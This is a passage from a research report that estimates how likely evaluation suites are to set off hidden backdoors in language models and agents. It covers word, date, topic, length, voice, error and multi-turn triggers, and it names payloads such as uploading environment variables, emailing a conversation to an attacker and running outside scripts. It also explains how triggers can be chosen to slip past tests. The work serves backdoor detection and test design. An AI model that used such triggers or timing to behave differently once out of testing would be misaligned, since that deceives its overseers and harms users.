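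The lowest rates in the table are imprecise. A printed value of 0.1 per cent could mean anything from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent, which puts the chance of an activation in 1,000 queries anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. Chance adds more uncertainty. If a single run of 5,000 queries produced five activations, a 95 per cent interval for the true rate would run from about 0.03 to 0.23 per cent. The paper's results are averages over three training runs, which narrows the interval somewhat. The figures are therefore too imprecise to show whether a fifth word makes any difference, but the drop from around 50 activations with one word to around 13 with two is much too large to be noise.

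The rates also apply only to short, general instructions like Alpaca's. They would probably be higher for a benchmark on the same subject as the trigger words.

The payload in these measurements was a sequence of tool calls, but most benchmarks give the model no tools. A query containing all the trigger words could therefore still produce an ordinary-looking answer. The model might instead write out the call as text, which a reader would find strange, but the published rates don't show whether this happens. The safest assumption is that only tests with tools count. If 2,000 prompts in a suite of 100,000 come with suitable tools, a rate of 0.1 per cent gives two expected activations instead of a hundred. The chance of at least one is then still 86 per cent, but with only 100 such prompts it would be about 10 per cent.

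### How far a trigger spreads

Near matches are hard to account for because the attacker's wording does not determine which of them will work. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) mapped the near matches for two triggers. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that adapts a language model to a particular task, and people share many thousands of them online. Lelle's adapters turn a small model into a filter that labels each incoming prompt as benign or as an injection, which is an attempt to override a model's instructions.

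The main trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". RFCs are numbered documents that set out internet standards, and programmers often cite them like this. The backdoored filter labelled an injection benign when the citation came before it. To see what else would work, Lelle put 42 different openings, in ten categories, in front of the injections in the test set and counted how many the filter labelled benign. Lelle ran the experiment on two base models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and also planted a different trigger in Qwen, "system override authorized by admin token A7X".

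The table compares one model from each set-up, all trained on the same amount of poisoned data. The Llama and override columns show the most reliable of three training runs.

| Text before the injection | RFC trigger, Qwen | RFC trigger, Llama | Override trigger, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Close variants of the trigger | 98% | 74% | 70% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 92% | 26% | 1% |
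| An RFC without a section number | 81% | 27% | 1% |
| Another technical standard, with a section number | 20% | 48% | 0% |
| Another technical standard, without one | 16% | 59% | 1% |
| A legal citation | 3% | 48% | 0% |
| A random rare phrase | 3% | 22% | 1% |
| A claim of authority | 1% | 8% | 3% |

In Qwen, the backdoor with the RFC trigger also responded to almost any other RFC citation, but rarely to other standards cited in the same form. With twice as many poisoned examples, other RFC citations set off the backdoor 90 to 96 per cent of the time, while the rate for other standards stayed at 17 or 18 per cent. The model had in effect learned "RFC" as the trigger. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation, because the backdoor responds to a particular piece of text rather than to the general idea of a technical citation.

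For this trigger, less reliable backdoors were also harder to set off by accident. When the exact trigger worked only 53 per cent of the time, other RFC citations with section numbers worked 26 per cent of the time.

In Llama, the same training data produced a different trigger, the opening "per" in lower case. In the two runs where the backdoor worked well, openings that began with those letters set it off 84 and 90 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6 and 10 per cent for other openings. "Perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, set it off 85 and 90 per cent of the time, apparently because Llama's tokeniser splits "perfunctory" so that its first token is "per". The capitalised "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2" worked only 5 and 8 per cent of the time.

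How many test prompts would set off the Llama backdoor depends on details that Lelle did not test. "Per" is probably the most common form at the start of a prompt, because people usually capitalize the first word of a sentence, but Lelle tested only "per" and "PER". A common word such as "perform" may also have its own token, in which case it might not set off the backdoor. Lelle tested these openings only at the start of the prompt, so it is unclear whether "per" in mid-sentence would work too. If it did, a large share of ordinary prompts could set off the backdoor.

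The override trigger spread much less, even though it consists mostly of common English words. None of the RFC citations or other categories exceeded 3 per cent. In one of the three runs, the exact trigger worked 82 per cent of the time. Replacing "authorized" with "approved", or changing the last letter of "A7X", lowered the rate to 78 per cent, and putting everything in capitals lowered it to 42 per cent.

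This trigger may be less narrow than it appears, however. Each of the three variants kept the whole phrase and changed one feature. Lelle did not try "system override" or "admin token" alone, although similar fragments worked well for Yang and colleagues. Computer security tests could easily contain either.

Lelle suggests that the model can tie the payload to a rare, distinctive word such as "RFC", but learns a longer pattern from the override phrase because that phrase contains no such word. This would fit the two Qwen results. It does not explain why Llama tied the payload to "per", a common word, when "RFC" was available, and Lelle says the cause is unknown. The Amazon classifier's reliance on "last weekend" also does not fit a simple preference for rare words.

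### Guessing the reach of an unknown trigger

Lelle also tested how close a set of guesses must come to the trigger to reveal the backdoor. The test used two measures, the average success rate across a set of openings and the gap between the most successful opening and that average. On 30 adapters with the RFC backdoor in Qwen, at various strengths, a set of 21 openings that included the trigger caught all 30 by either measure. Removing the trigger made no difference, because five other RFC citations remained. With those removed too, the remaining 15 openings caught 26 adapters by the average and 25 by the gap. All the adapters they missed had weak backdoors.

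For the override trigger, guesses were much less useful when Lelle left out the trigger and its variants. The gap was between 1.9 and 3.1 percentage points for the three backdoored adapters and 2.9 for a clean one, so it did not distinguish them. The average separated them slightly better, at 0.8 to 1.9 per cent for the backdoored adapters and 0.4 per cent for the clean one. All these thresholds and comparisons rest on very few clean adapters, four for the RFC trigger and one for the override trigger.

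These searches were deliberate, but the same reasoning applies to accidents. Even a tester who knew the attacker's exact wording would not know which inputs set off the backdoor. Suppose a suite has 10,000 independent prompts and, to use invented base rates, the exact RFC trigger occurs in one prompt in 100 million, any RFC citation in one in 2,000, and an opening "per" in one in 10,000. If only the exact wording works, the chance of an accidental activation is 0.01 per cent. If any RFC citation works 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 99 per cent. If an opening "per" works 90 per cent of the time, it is about 59 per cent. Lelle's two models show that one trigger phrase can lead to either of the last two cases.

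A sensible estimate for an ordinary phrase is therefore a range. The exact phrase gives the low end, and the most common word or short fragment that could plausibly work alone gives the high end. The range will often run from almost no chance to near certainty. There is little evidence for narrowing it. Lelle's study is a single-author preprint with two triggers, small models and a filter that answers in one word. A larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, also responded every time to at least one opening other than the exact RFC trigger, so responses to other phrases are not confined to the smallest models.

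The payload further lowers the odds that a tester will notice the backdoor. Lelle's filter labels harmless prompts benign with or without the backdoor, so an RFC citation in a networking question has no visible effect. The backdoor shows only when the citation comes before an injection. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 prompts are injections, and RFC citations are no more common in them than in other prompts, the expected number of visible activations falls from 4.5 to 0.045, and the chance of seeing at least one falls from 99 per cent to about 4 per cent.

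## Dates and topics as triggers

A date or topic trigger depends on what the input means. Many wordings can satisfy it, so counting one string no longer gives the base rate. For example, a log file can record the first second of 2026 as 1767225600, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. A search for "2026" would miss that timestamp and would wrongly count a prompt in which 2026 is a price.

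Counting the prompts on a topic requires a human reader or a classifier, and neither gives an exact base rate. If a tester reads 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and three are on the topic, the estimated base rate is 0.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.06 to 0.9 per cent. Rarer topics require much larger samples, and classifiers make errors. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is on the topic and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In a suite of 100,000 prompts, it would flag about ten correctly and 100 wrongly, so the raw count would be about eleven times the true number. A person could read all 110 or so flagged prompts in an afternoon and remove the false positives.

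A prompt on the right topic may still not produce the payload. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* found that topic triggers were generally better than fixed tokens at making a model negative about a subject, but that both kinds worked poorly at making it positive. A backdoor meant to make a model praise a politician could therefore have an attack success rate well below 100 per cent, and some questions about that politician would get ordinary answers.

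### How a model learns the date during a test

A backdoor with a date trigger may go off whenever the input mentions the date, or only when the model takes that date to be today's. Mentions are common in some tests, such as history questions, and searching for the usual ways of writing the date will find most of them. Statements of today's date are less common, because many test inputs don't include one.

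A model can learn the date most directly from the system prompt, if the developer has written it there. An agent can also check the computer's clock or look at when files last changed. These may disagree, because an isolated test computer often takes its clock from the machine it runs on, while the files may keep the dates on which someone prepared the task. A news story about an event the model doesn't recognize may also suggest that time has passed since its training. A benchmark written in 2024 can't include real news from 2026, though an agent that browses the live web could come across it.

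Without any of these, the model has to guess the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this guess in two ways. The first had the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the first year at which it preferred "is", "are" or "will" to "was" or "were". The second asked for the current year directly. With both methods, the guesses of models trained to follow instructions fell within one year of the end of their post-training data. Two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, answered 2023 to all ten direct prompts, but with an average probability of only 60 and 52.5 per cent.

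A model will therefore usually treat an undated benchmark question as if it were asked in the past. If its training data ends in early 2025, it will probably treat an undated question in October 2026 as if the year were 2024 or 2025. A backdoor that depended on the model's guess at the year might go off on thousands of undated questions if its trigger were 2025, and on few or none if its trigger were 2027. Nobody seems to have measured whether a guess alone can set off a date trigger. In the published examples below, the date is written in the prompt.

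When testers do supply a date, it changes some of the model's behaviour much more than the rest. In tests across 351 target years, van Adrichem and colleagues found that putting a different year in the system prompt changed the model's stated year in 94.6 per cent of cases, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7 per cent. A tester who writes that today is 1 March 2030 would probably set off a backdoor tied to the stated date, but might not set off one tied to the sense of time the model acquired in pretraining.

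In the same study, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the larger OLMo 2 model's internal representation of a real year with that of a four-digit number that was not a year. When they did this in the early layers, the model's choice of verb tense followed the new number more than 90 per cent of the time. At that stage, the model seems to treat any number that looks like a year as one. A price or a network port of 2026 could therefore be a near match for a date trigger, although they did not test this on a backdoored model.

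### Dates before and after the tests end

If every test states the real date, a trigger for the current year is present in every input, and the first test will probably set off the backdoor. A past date can also appear as today's date when a test uses an old system prompt or an archived computer. A date after the tests end appears as today's date only if testers set the clock forward. Until they do, running more tests doesn't raise the chance that one will contain the trigger.

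Such a date avoids the trade-off between reach and exposure. It can have a base rate of zero throughout testing, then appear overnight for every user whose system prompt gives the date.

The best-known date trigger comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues trained models that were helpful during evaluation but could switch to harmful behaviour in response to something as ordinary as the current year in a system prompt. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

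In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a year trigger in an agent that runs commands on a computer. They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, and generated 1,000 routine programming requests, such as undoing the last saved change to some code. The model learned to only carry out the request when the system prompt gave a date between 2015 and 2025. When the date was in 2026, it learned to also upload the computer's environment variables, which can include passwords, to an attacker.

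The finished model produced the payload in 99.6 per cent of tests with a 2026 date and in 0.7 per cent of tests with an earlier one. Both figures are averages over 21 temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words.

Suppose a laboratory had run 500 tasks of this kind in December 2025 with the true date in each system prompt. None would have contained the exact trigger, but at a false activation rate of 0.7 per cent, they would still have produced three or four payloads on average, with a 97 per cent chance of at least one. The same 500 tasks run in January 2026 would have set off the backdoor about 498 times.

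The 0.7 per cent is a rough figure, however. Pallakonda and colleagues set aside 100 requests for testing, but nearly all their percentages match whole numbers out of 89, so some requests probably dropped out. The average would then come from about 13 payloads in 1,869 answers, all to the same 89 requests, and one or two unusual requests could account for most of the 13. The rate peaked at 2.2 per cent at a low temperature, but that is two requests out of 89, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 8 per cent.

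The rate also covers only requests that need the command line and come with a stated date from 2015 to 2025. The published results do not show whether dates in 2025 were riskier than dates in 2015.

When the date was in 2026, the model's written reply mentioned the upload in only 0.16 per cent of cases. A grader that read only the reply would almost always miss the payload, but one that compared the commands with the user's request could easily catch it. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell from 81 to 57 per cent, and Pallakonda and colleagues suggest treating such drops as a warning sign. But nearly all of the fall came with the first stage of fine-tuning, and no comparison model had the same training without the payload, so narrow fine-tuning might have lowered the score by itself.

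It is also unclear what the model would do in 2027. Its training data paired 2026 with the payload and the eleven years before with normal behaviour, which fits both "in 2026" and "from 2026 on". A tester who set the clock to a later year, such as 2030, would set off the backdoor if the model had learned the second rule, but not if it had learned the first.

A model can infer a rule from the dates in its training data and then respond to a date that appears nowhere in that data. Researchers call a backdoor whose trigger is inferred like this an inductive backdoor. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* and 2025 work by Betley and colleagues as evidence that an attacker can induce backdoor behaviour by manipulating the current year. Even a complete copy of the training data would not contain the inferred trigger, so a tester would have no string to count.

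### A topic and a task in the same prompt

Some backdoors show up only when a topic coincides with a particular kind of task. If political content makes a model write insecure code, neither political questions nor ordinary programming exercises will expose the backdoor, because a test needs both political content and a coding task. A backdoor that slants the model's answers about politics can show up in any political conversation.

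Suppose a suite has 100,000 prompts, of which 2,000 are political and 5,000 are coding tasks. If the two were independent, the share of prompts that are both would be

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 100 prompts, and a reliable backdoor would go off about a hundred times. In practice the political prompts probably come from a test of even-handedness and the coding tasks from a coding benchmark. The true number could easily be zero. Multiplying separate rates usually underestimates how often ordinary words meet, but for topics and tasks it can give far too high an answer, because test writers keep them in separate benchmarks.

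In real use, political topics and coding requests are not kept separate. A campaign group that builds a coding assistant may describe its cause in the system prompt, which makes every coding request political as well. The base rate for that group is then 100 per cent, even if it is zero in the tests.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted several backdoors with conditions of this sort in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open model. One makes the model favour redistributing wealth, but only when the user claims to work for the US federal government and asks about policy. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of political prompts would include many policy questions, but they could set off this backdoor only if the user in some of them also claimed a federal job.

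Another backdoor responds to users who express an obsession with Harry Potter, and its payload is a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the books. An ordinary question about the books does not set it off. To test their detection method, Haselhorst and colleagues assembled 518 groups of ten prompts. Most were everyday requests, but a few groups were deliberately close to the triggers. One group was about Harry Potter, and another expressed obsession with a fictional franchise. Neither group met the full condition, so the 5,180 prompts covered the topic and the attitude separately but never together.

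In the researchers' tests, this trigger produced the payload every time it should have and, to the nearest per cent, never when it should not have. Earlier in training, the same backdoor had also gone off on a substantial share of the inputs that should not have triggered it. When the researchers tried to train versions that would evade their own detector, these produced the payload on only 13 to 48 per cent of the right inputs and on 2 to 13 per cent of the wrong ones. A topic trigger can therefore be very precise or quite imprecise, depending on how the training went, and a tester can't tell which from its description alone.

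A backdoor with a common trigger can also go unnoticed. A third backdoor answers openly racist prompts with sexist remarks that are not racist, and it is more likely to do so the more racist the prompt is. Many safety suites contain racist prompts, so testing would probably set it off by accident. But a grader that checked only for racism, or read only the first few words, could pass the answer.

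### One Harry Potter question in 512

Bullwinkel and colleagues had often recovered triggers by letting a backdoored model write the user's message. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, sampling 512 messages of up to 30 tokens and having Claude Opus 4.7 label them. One was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire".

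This question was a near match to the trigger, not an accidental activation. The model happened to write it, whereas an activation begins with input from a test. The payload, a Voldemort quotation, did not follow. The question also lacks the obsessive tone that the trigger requires, and the researchers say it would not have set off the backdoor if someone had typed it in.

The single Harry Potter question among the 512 texts is weak evidence, even as a clue. It represents a rate of about 0.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.005 to 1.1 per cent. Harry Potter is popular enough that a clean model might well write about the books as often, and the experiment included no count from a clean model. A tester who didn't already know about the backdoor would have had no reason to pick out this question. However, the researchers' detection method, which compares the model's internal activity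 with that of a reference model, ranked it second of the 512, between a bare number and a piece of arithmetic.

These results may differ from Microsoft's because of the training data. Half of the examples in the Microsoft study contained the trigger, compared with about 5 per cent here. The Microsoft trigger was also a fixed string that a model could memorise, whereas the Harry Potter examples expressed the condition in many ways.

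### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A topic can change how well a released model does an unrelated task. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. A typical version specified that the code was for a particular kind of organisation in a particular place. The researchers sent each of the 6,050 combinations to the model five times, and a language model judged how secure the code was. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, the judge was right about vulnerable code 91 per cent of the time.

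With no added details, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent, a relative increase of 43 per cent. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code, although none of the added details was relevant to the tasks.

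The Tibet figure would be weak evidence by itself. Each version of the system prompt received 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 answers, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred. CrowdStrike compared 120 altered prompts with the baseline, so a few such gaps would be expected even if the wording had no effect. Chance less easily explains why the worst results are concentrated in subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

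There is no evidence that anyone planted this behaviour. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to respect Chinese political rules may have led it to associate certain names with negative behaviour in general. This would be at most a natural backdoor, in this report's terms. Haselhorst and colleagues found a modest internal sign that two other models, Qwen2.5 and an older DeepSeek model, treat politically sensitive Chinese topics differently, but they also caution that their comparison cannot establish intent.

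Whatever its cause, this effect might not show up in an ordinary test suite. If five of the suite's 1,000 coding tasks happened to mention Tibet, an increase in the rate of vulnerable answers from 19 to 27.2 per cent on those five would add, on average, less than half a vulnerable answer to the roughly 190 expected anyway. A tester would need about 400 independent answers with the topic and 400 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

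The same study also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, an effect far easier to see than the previous one. It often refused after planning the full answer in its reasoning. If refusals were independent, five such requests would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one refusal.

### Moving the clock and crossing topics with tasks

Changing the date in a test takes almost no effort, but how much it helps depends on how the tester chooses the new dates. The table gives the chance of at least one activation in 1,000 tests run in October 2026. It assumes a backdoor that depends on the date in the system prompt, always activates on the trigger date and never activates on a near match.

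| Trigger | True date in every test | 1 January 2030 in every test | A random day from the next five years in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any day in 2026 | 100% | 0% | near certain |
| Any day from 2027 on | 0% | 100% | near certain |
| Any day in 2028 | 0% | 0% | near certain |
| One particular month in 2028 | 0% | 0% | near certain |
| One particular day in 2028 | 0% | 0% | 42% |

Testing with a single date in the far future exposes a backdoor that stays active once its date has passed, but misses one that is active only for a limited period. Testing with random dates catches nearly all of these triggers, and running 5,000 tests raises the chance of catching one that is active for a single day from 42 to 94 per cent. On a real computer, the tester would also have to change the clock, and the dates on files and web pages might still contradict the new setting.

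Testers can combine topics and tasks in the same way. If they gave each of the 5,000 coding tasks in the earlier example a system prompt on a subject chosen at random from a list of 500, each subject would come up in about ten coding tasks, and the chance that a given subject never came up would be about 1 in 20,000. This would add pairings of coding and subject that the suite lacked, without making it larger. Trying every task with every subject would take 2.5 million tests, but that isn't necessary to set off a backdoor with a high attack success rate.

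A tester with 5,000 tasks could run 400 on each of about a dozen subjects, or ten on each of 500. The first plan can detect a small change in quality, but only if the tester has guessed the subject. The second is better suited to finding an obvious payload when the subject is unknown, but ten tasks per subject would be far too few to detect an effect as slight as the one in DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike's study resembles the first plan, and its researchers could anticipate which subjects to try.

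A trigger may also need both a topic and a date. If each of the 5,000 coding tasks has a random subject from the list of 500 and a random day from the next five years, about three quarters of the days fall in 2028 or later. For a backdoor that needs one particular subject and any date from 2028 on, seven or eight tasks would match on average, and at least one activation would be almost certain. If it needs one particular month, the chance of any activation falls to 15 per cent, and for a single day it is about 0.5 per cent. These figures assume that the attacker's subject is on the list. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that it is, combining subjects with dates cannot raise the odds of an exact match above 30 per cent, however many tasks the tester adds.

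## Features of the situation as triggers

A trigger can also be a circumstance, such as the length of the input, the voice that speaks it or an error during a task. Searching the test files for a word or subject will not find this kind of trigger. The odds of setting off the backdoor by accident depend on whether the tests reproduce the circumstance, and many test suites do so either constantly or never.

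### Input length

Wen and colleagues tested a scenario in which an innocent user sets off a length trigger. The payload was a tool call that emails the conversation to an attacker. The researchers simulated ordinary conversations and counted how often the model produced the call with the correct history in it.

| Length of the conversation | Trials | Trials with the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
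| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

The last figure comes from 24 of 32 trials, so the true rate could be from about 57 to 89 per cent. Nearly every agent session and long-document test is longer than 700 tokens, so a suite of a thousand would set off this backdoor hundreds of times. WildBench's 1,024 prompts average 499 tokens. If 15 per cent of them were over 700, they would produce about 115 payloads.

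The risk from short questions is harder to judge because the 1 per cent in the table comes from a single conversation. If every short input had that rate, a thousand benchmark questions would almost certainly set off the backdoor at least once. But the effect of length is gradual, and lengths just below the threshold act as near matches. In another experiment, with a threshold of 64 tokens, the model revealed its system prompt in 15 per cent of trials at 60 tokens and in all of them at 67. The single conversation in the table may therefore have been just under 500 tokens, and questions of 50 or 100 tokens might never produce the payload.

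When the trigger is input length, the attacker chooses the threshold. MT-Bench's average prompt, at 92 tokens, would meet a threshold of 64 tokens but not one of 700. If the threshold were above the longest test input, no test in the suite would set off the backdoor. Users with longer sessions would be the first to trigger it, unless the product cuts conversations off before they reach the threshold.

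Wen and colleagues also trained models to respond to one exact prompt length, with success rates of 97 to 100 per cent in the three models for which they give figures. If one prompt in 1,000 has exactly the right number of tokens, a suite of 10,000 prompts contains about ten matches. Lengths one token away can also set off the backdoor. Exact matches are scarcer in long agent sessions. If a session calls the model 50 times while its input grows to 100,000 tokens, the model sees only 50 of the 100,000 possible lengths, so the chance that one of them matches the trigger is about 1 in 2,000. In 3,200 such sessions, the chance of at least one match would be 80 per cent.

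Some test programs pad short inputs to a common length with filler that the model ignores, but this padding doesn't help set off a backdoor triggered by length. A model with a threshold of 90 tokens gave the attacker's answer to 26.7 per cent of 50-token inputs, with or without 50 tokens of ignored filler, because the attacker's answer is sometimes the right one. It gave that answer to all inputs with 100 tokens of real text. Testers can therefore ask the same question at several lengths, using real text, and look for an abrupt change in behaviour, as Wen and colleagues suggest.

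Combining length with a word can produce a looser trigger than the attacker intended. In one experiment, the payload was supposed to require both an opening "cf" and a minimum length. After the simplest form of training, the model also responded to "cf" in inputs that were too short. The trigger's base rate would then be closer to that of "cf" alone than to that of the combination. More careful training removed most of this effect.

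### Who is speaking

A test suite can contain inputs of every length but from very few people. *You Are the Trigger* mainly used the voice of the actor Judi Dench as its trigger and the transcript "I am hacked" as its payload. The table shows how often four models produced that payload, averaged over three training runs. Whisper and Parakeet only transcribe speech, while the two Qwen models are language models that accept audio. The recordings of Dench came from the VoxCeleb2 collection, and the last three columns are ordinary speech benchmarks.

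| Model | Dench | Other VoxCeleb2 speakers | LibriSpeech | FLEURS | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Parakeet | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 26% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92% | 3.8% | 0% | 19% | 0.2% |

Running FLEURS on the 7B model would produce "I am hacked" in about a fifth of the transcripts. The 3B model's average rate is higher, but it varied greatly between training runs. With Whisper, the only sign on the same benchmark would be a higher word error rate, which rose from 6.7 to 13.2 per cent.

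Whisper's 1.7 per cent is also an average over three runs with different results. The test used 80 clips of other speakers, and the published average and spread are consistent with four false activations in one run and none in the other two. By the rule of three, even a run with no false activations in 80 clips would only show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 27.

Voices similar to the trigger voice are more likely to set off the backdoor by accident. For each of five trigger voices, *You Are the Trigger* tested 20 clips from each of the 16 speakers whose voices were closest by an automatic measure. When the trigger was Naomi Watts's voice, Whisper-medium produced the payload on 10.9 per cent of these clips, or about 35 of 320, spread over ten of the speakers. Michael Sheen's voice led to almost no false activations in any of the three sizes of Whisper. False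 activations can also be concentrated in a few speakers. When the largest Whisper model was trained with Dench's voice as the trigger, two people accounted for all 22 false activations from speakers with her accent.

The number of speakers therefore matters more than the number of recordings. One part of LibriSpeech has 28,539 recordings by 251 readers. If one reader in 100 had a voice that reliably set off the backdoor, a test with 251 readers would have a 92 per cent chance of including such a voice, and a test with 16 readers would have a 15 per cent chance. These chances would be the same however many recordings each reader made.

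Typed test prompts can also come from only a few authors. In Anthropic's audit of Opus 5, for example, two investigator models wrote most of the users' words. Suppose a backdoor responds to one person's writing style, and one writer in 1,000 has a style close enough to set it off. A test suite written by 50 authors would have about a 5 per cent chance of including such a writer, and adding more prompts by the same authors would barely raise that chance.

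The payload can also be much harder to notice than "I am hacked". In another version, Whisper just added or removed a "not" in its transcripts of Dench. This worked on 35 per cent of her usable clips and affected 1.6 per cent of other people's. A word error score would count each change as one wrong word.

In a third version, 93 per cent of Whisper's transcripts of Dench and 1.7 per cent of its transcripts of other speakers contained an added instruction to transfer money. Four language-model agents that received Dench's altered transcripts made the transfer in 48 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the agent. An agent test that starts from typed text cannot set off this backdoor because it bypasses the speech model.

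### Errors and other events during agent work

An agent's input depends partly on what happens while it works. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a Microsoft method that plants a backdoor by altering fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports a demonstration in which an agent had to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model told the terminal to download and run an outside script.

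Programs usually report "connection refused" when they reach a computer but nothing there is accepting connections on the port they tried. Agents that start and stop servers will often get this error. Isolated test computers also produce many network failures, but often with other messages, such as a timeout or an unknown address, so a backdoor triggered by any network failure would go off much more often in testing than one that required this exact message.

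The table gives the chance that at least one session contains the error, for three assumed base rates. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified adds 500 software repairs, for a total of 589. Anthropic's audit had about 3,200 sessions.

| Sessions with the error | 89 sessions | 589 sessions | 3,200 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | near certain | near certain |
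| 1 in 200 | 36% | 95% | near certain |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4% | 26% | 80% |

These figures treat sessions as independent. In the audit's invented tool output, an error appears only if the investigator model includes one unprompted or the scenario requires one.

Unlike repeating a fixed question, repeating an agent task can raise the odds of setting off the backdoor, because the agent may take a different route each time and run into different errors. Stopping a task early lowers the odds. Zeng and colleagues normally recorded only two model calls per task, and eight in a longer version. In the web-server demonstration, a test that stopped after two calls would have ended before the error appeared.

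Zeng and colleagues used much more common triggers for their measurements. They chose strings such as "django" and "yml" that already appeared in about half of the recorded agent sessions, either in tool output or in the model's own text. Nemotron-Terminal-8B predicted the payload in 99.7 per cent of the sessions that contained "yml", and Qwen3.6-27B did so in 83.7 per cent of those that contained "django".

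Ordinary agent tests would set off these backdoors almost immediately. If half of the 589 tasks contained "django", Qwen would produce about 250 payloads. Yet the paper describes the backdoor as "invisible to benchmarks", and ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* quotes a Microsoft post saying the model "passes all evaluations". The evidence is that the edited Qwen models kept most of their scores on mathematics problems and Terminal-Bench when the requests did not contain the trigger. On Terminal-Bench, they solved 37 of 88 tasks and the original solved 41, a gap that chance could easily explain. "Django" is a web framework, and the word probably appears mostly in the SWE-bench tasks, which this comparison left out.

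The high base rate is specific to the experiment, since an attacker could choose a rarer string. But the experiment can't show that ordinary tests would miss a rarer one. ITPro also quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, who thinks preparation is justified but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique and recommends adding tests designed to uncover hidden triggers.

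In the Nemotron experiment with "yml", none of the 2,169 sessions and questions without the trigger led to the payload. If they were independent, the rule of three would put the false activation rate below about 1 in 720, which allows over a hundred activations in 100,000 inputs. The true limit is weaker because the whole evaluation set of 3,178 came from only 865 tasks and questions. These figures come from the model's predictions on recorded sessions, so an agent acting freely might behave differently.

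The program around the model also affects the attack success rate, because the payload must be in a format the program can execute. Zeng and colleagues trained a single backdoor for several agent programs. It produced the complete command in 75 per cent of triggered sessions with one program, 26 per cent with another and 40 per cent with a third whose format was absent from the training data. If a laboratory tests a model in one program and customers use another, the tests could set off fewer payloads even if they contain the trigger just as often.

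Some events can happen only at one organisation. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a production database server's name appearing in tool output. There is no reason for a general test suite to contain that name, but the organisation's own agents might read it every day.

### Triggers spread over a conversation or a task

*You Are the Trigger* mentions 2024 work by Tong and colleagues in which the trigger is several short strings spread across a conversation. If the strings must come in different messages, a single-message test can't contain the whole trigger, even if it contains one of the strings.

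Suppose a trigger requires three strings in different user messages, and each string appears in one message in 50, independently of the others. A conversation with three user messages has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of containing the complete trigger, and one with ten has about a 1 in 215 chance. In 120 independent conversations, the size of Anthropic's election test, the chance of at least one complete trigger would be about 0.6 per cent with three user messages each and 43 per cent with ten. But Anthropic's 120 conversations came from 12 scenarios, so the real odds are lower if the strings depend on the subject.

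A longer conversation is more likely to set off the backdoor by accident than the same number of messages sent separately. If the three strings must appear in a fixed order, the odds are roughly a sixth as high, since three strings can appear in six orders.

A robot's record of its own movements can contain a trigger in the same way. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) simulated four-legged robots that had to find their way out of a room. A language model chose each movement and kept a list of recent ones. The model was meant to order an emergency stop when the list contained a clockwise turn, a step to the right and a step to the left, in that order.

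Unlike the other backdoors, this one leaves the model itself unaltered. The company that supplies the controller wrote the rule as an extra sentence in the system prompt. The customer can't see that prompt, but anyone who could read it would find the rule at once.

The researchers tested three language models, with ten trials for each combination of model, robot and room. Every trial with the trigger ended in failure, as intended, except with one robot that started so close to a door that it got out before the trigger arrived.

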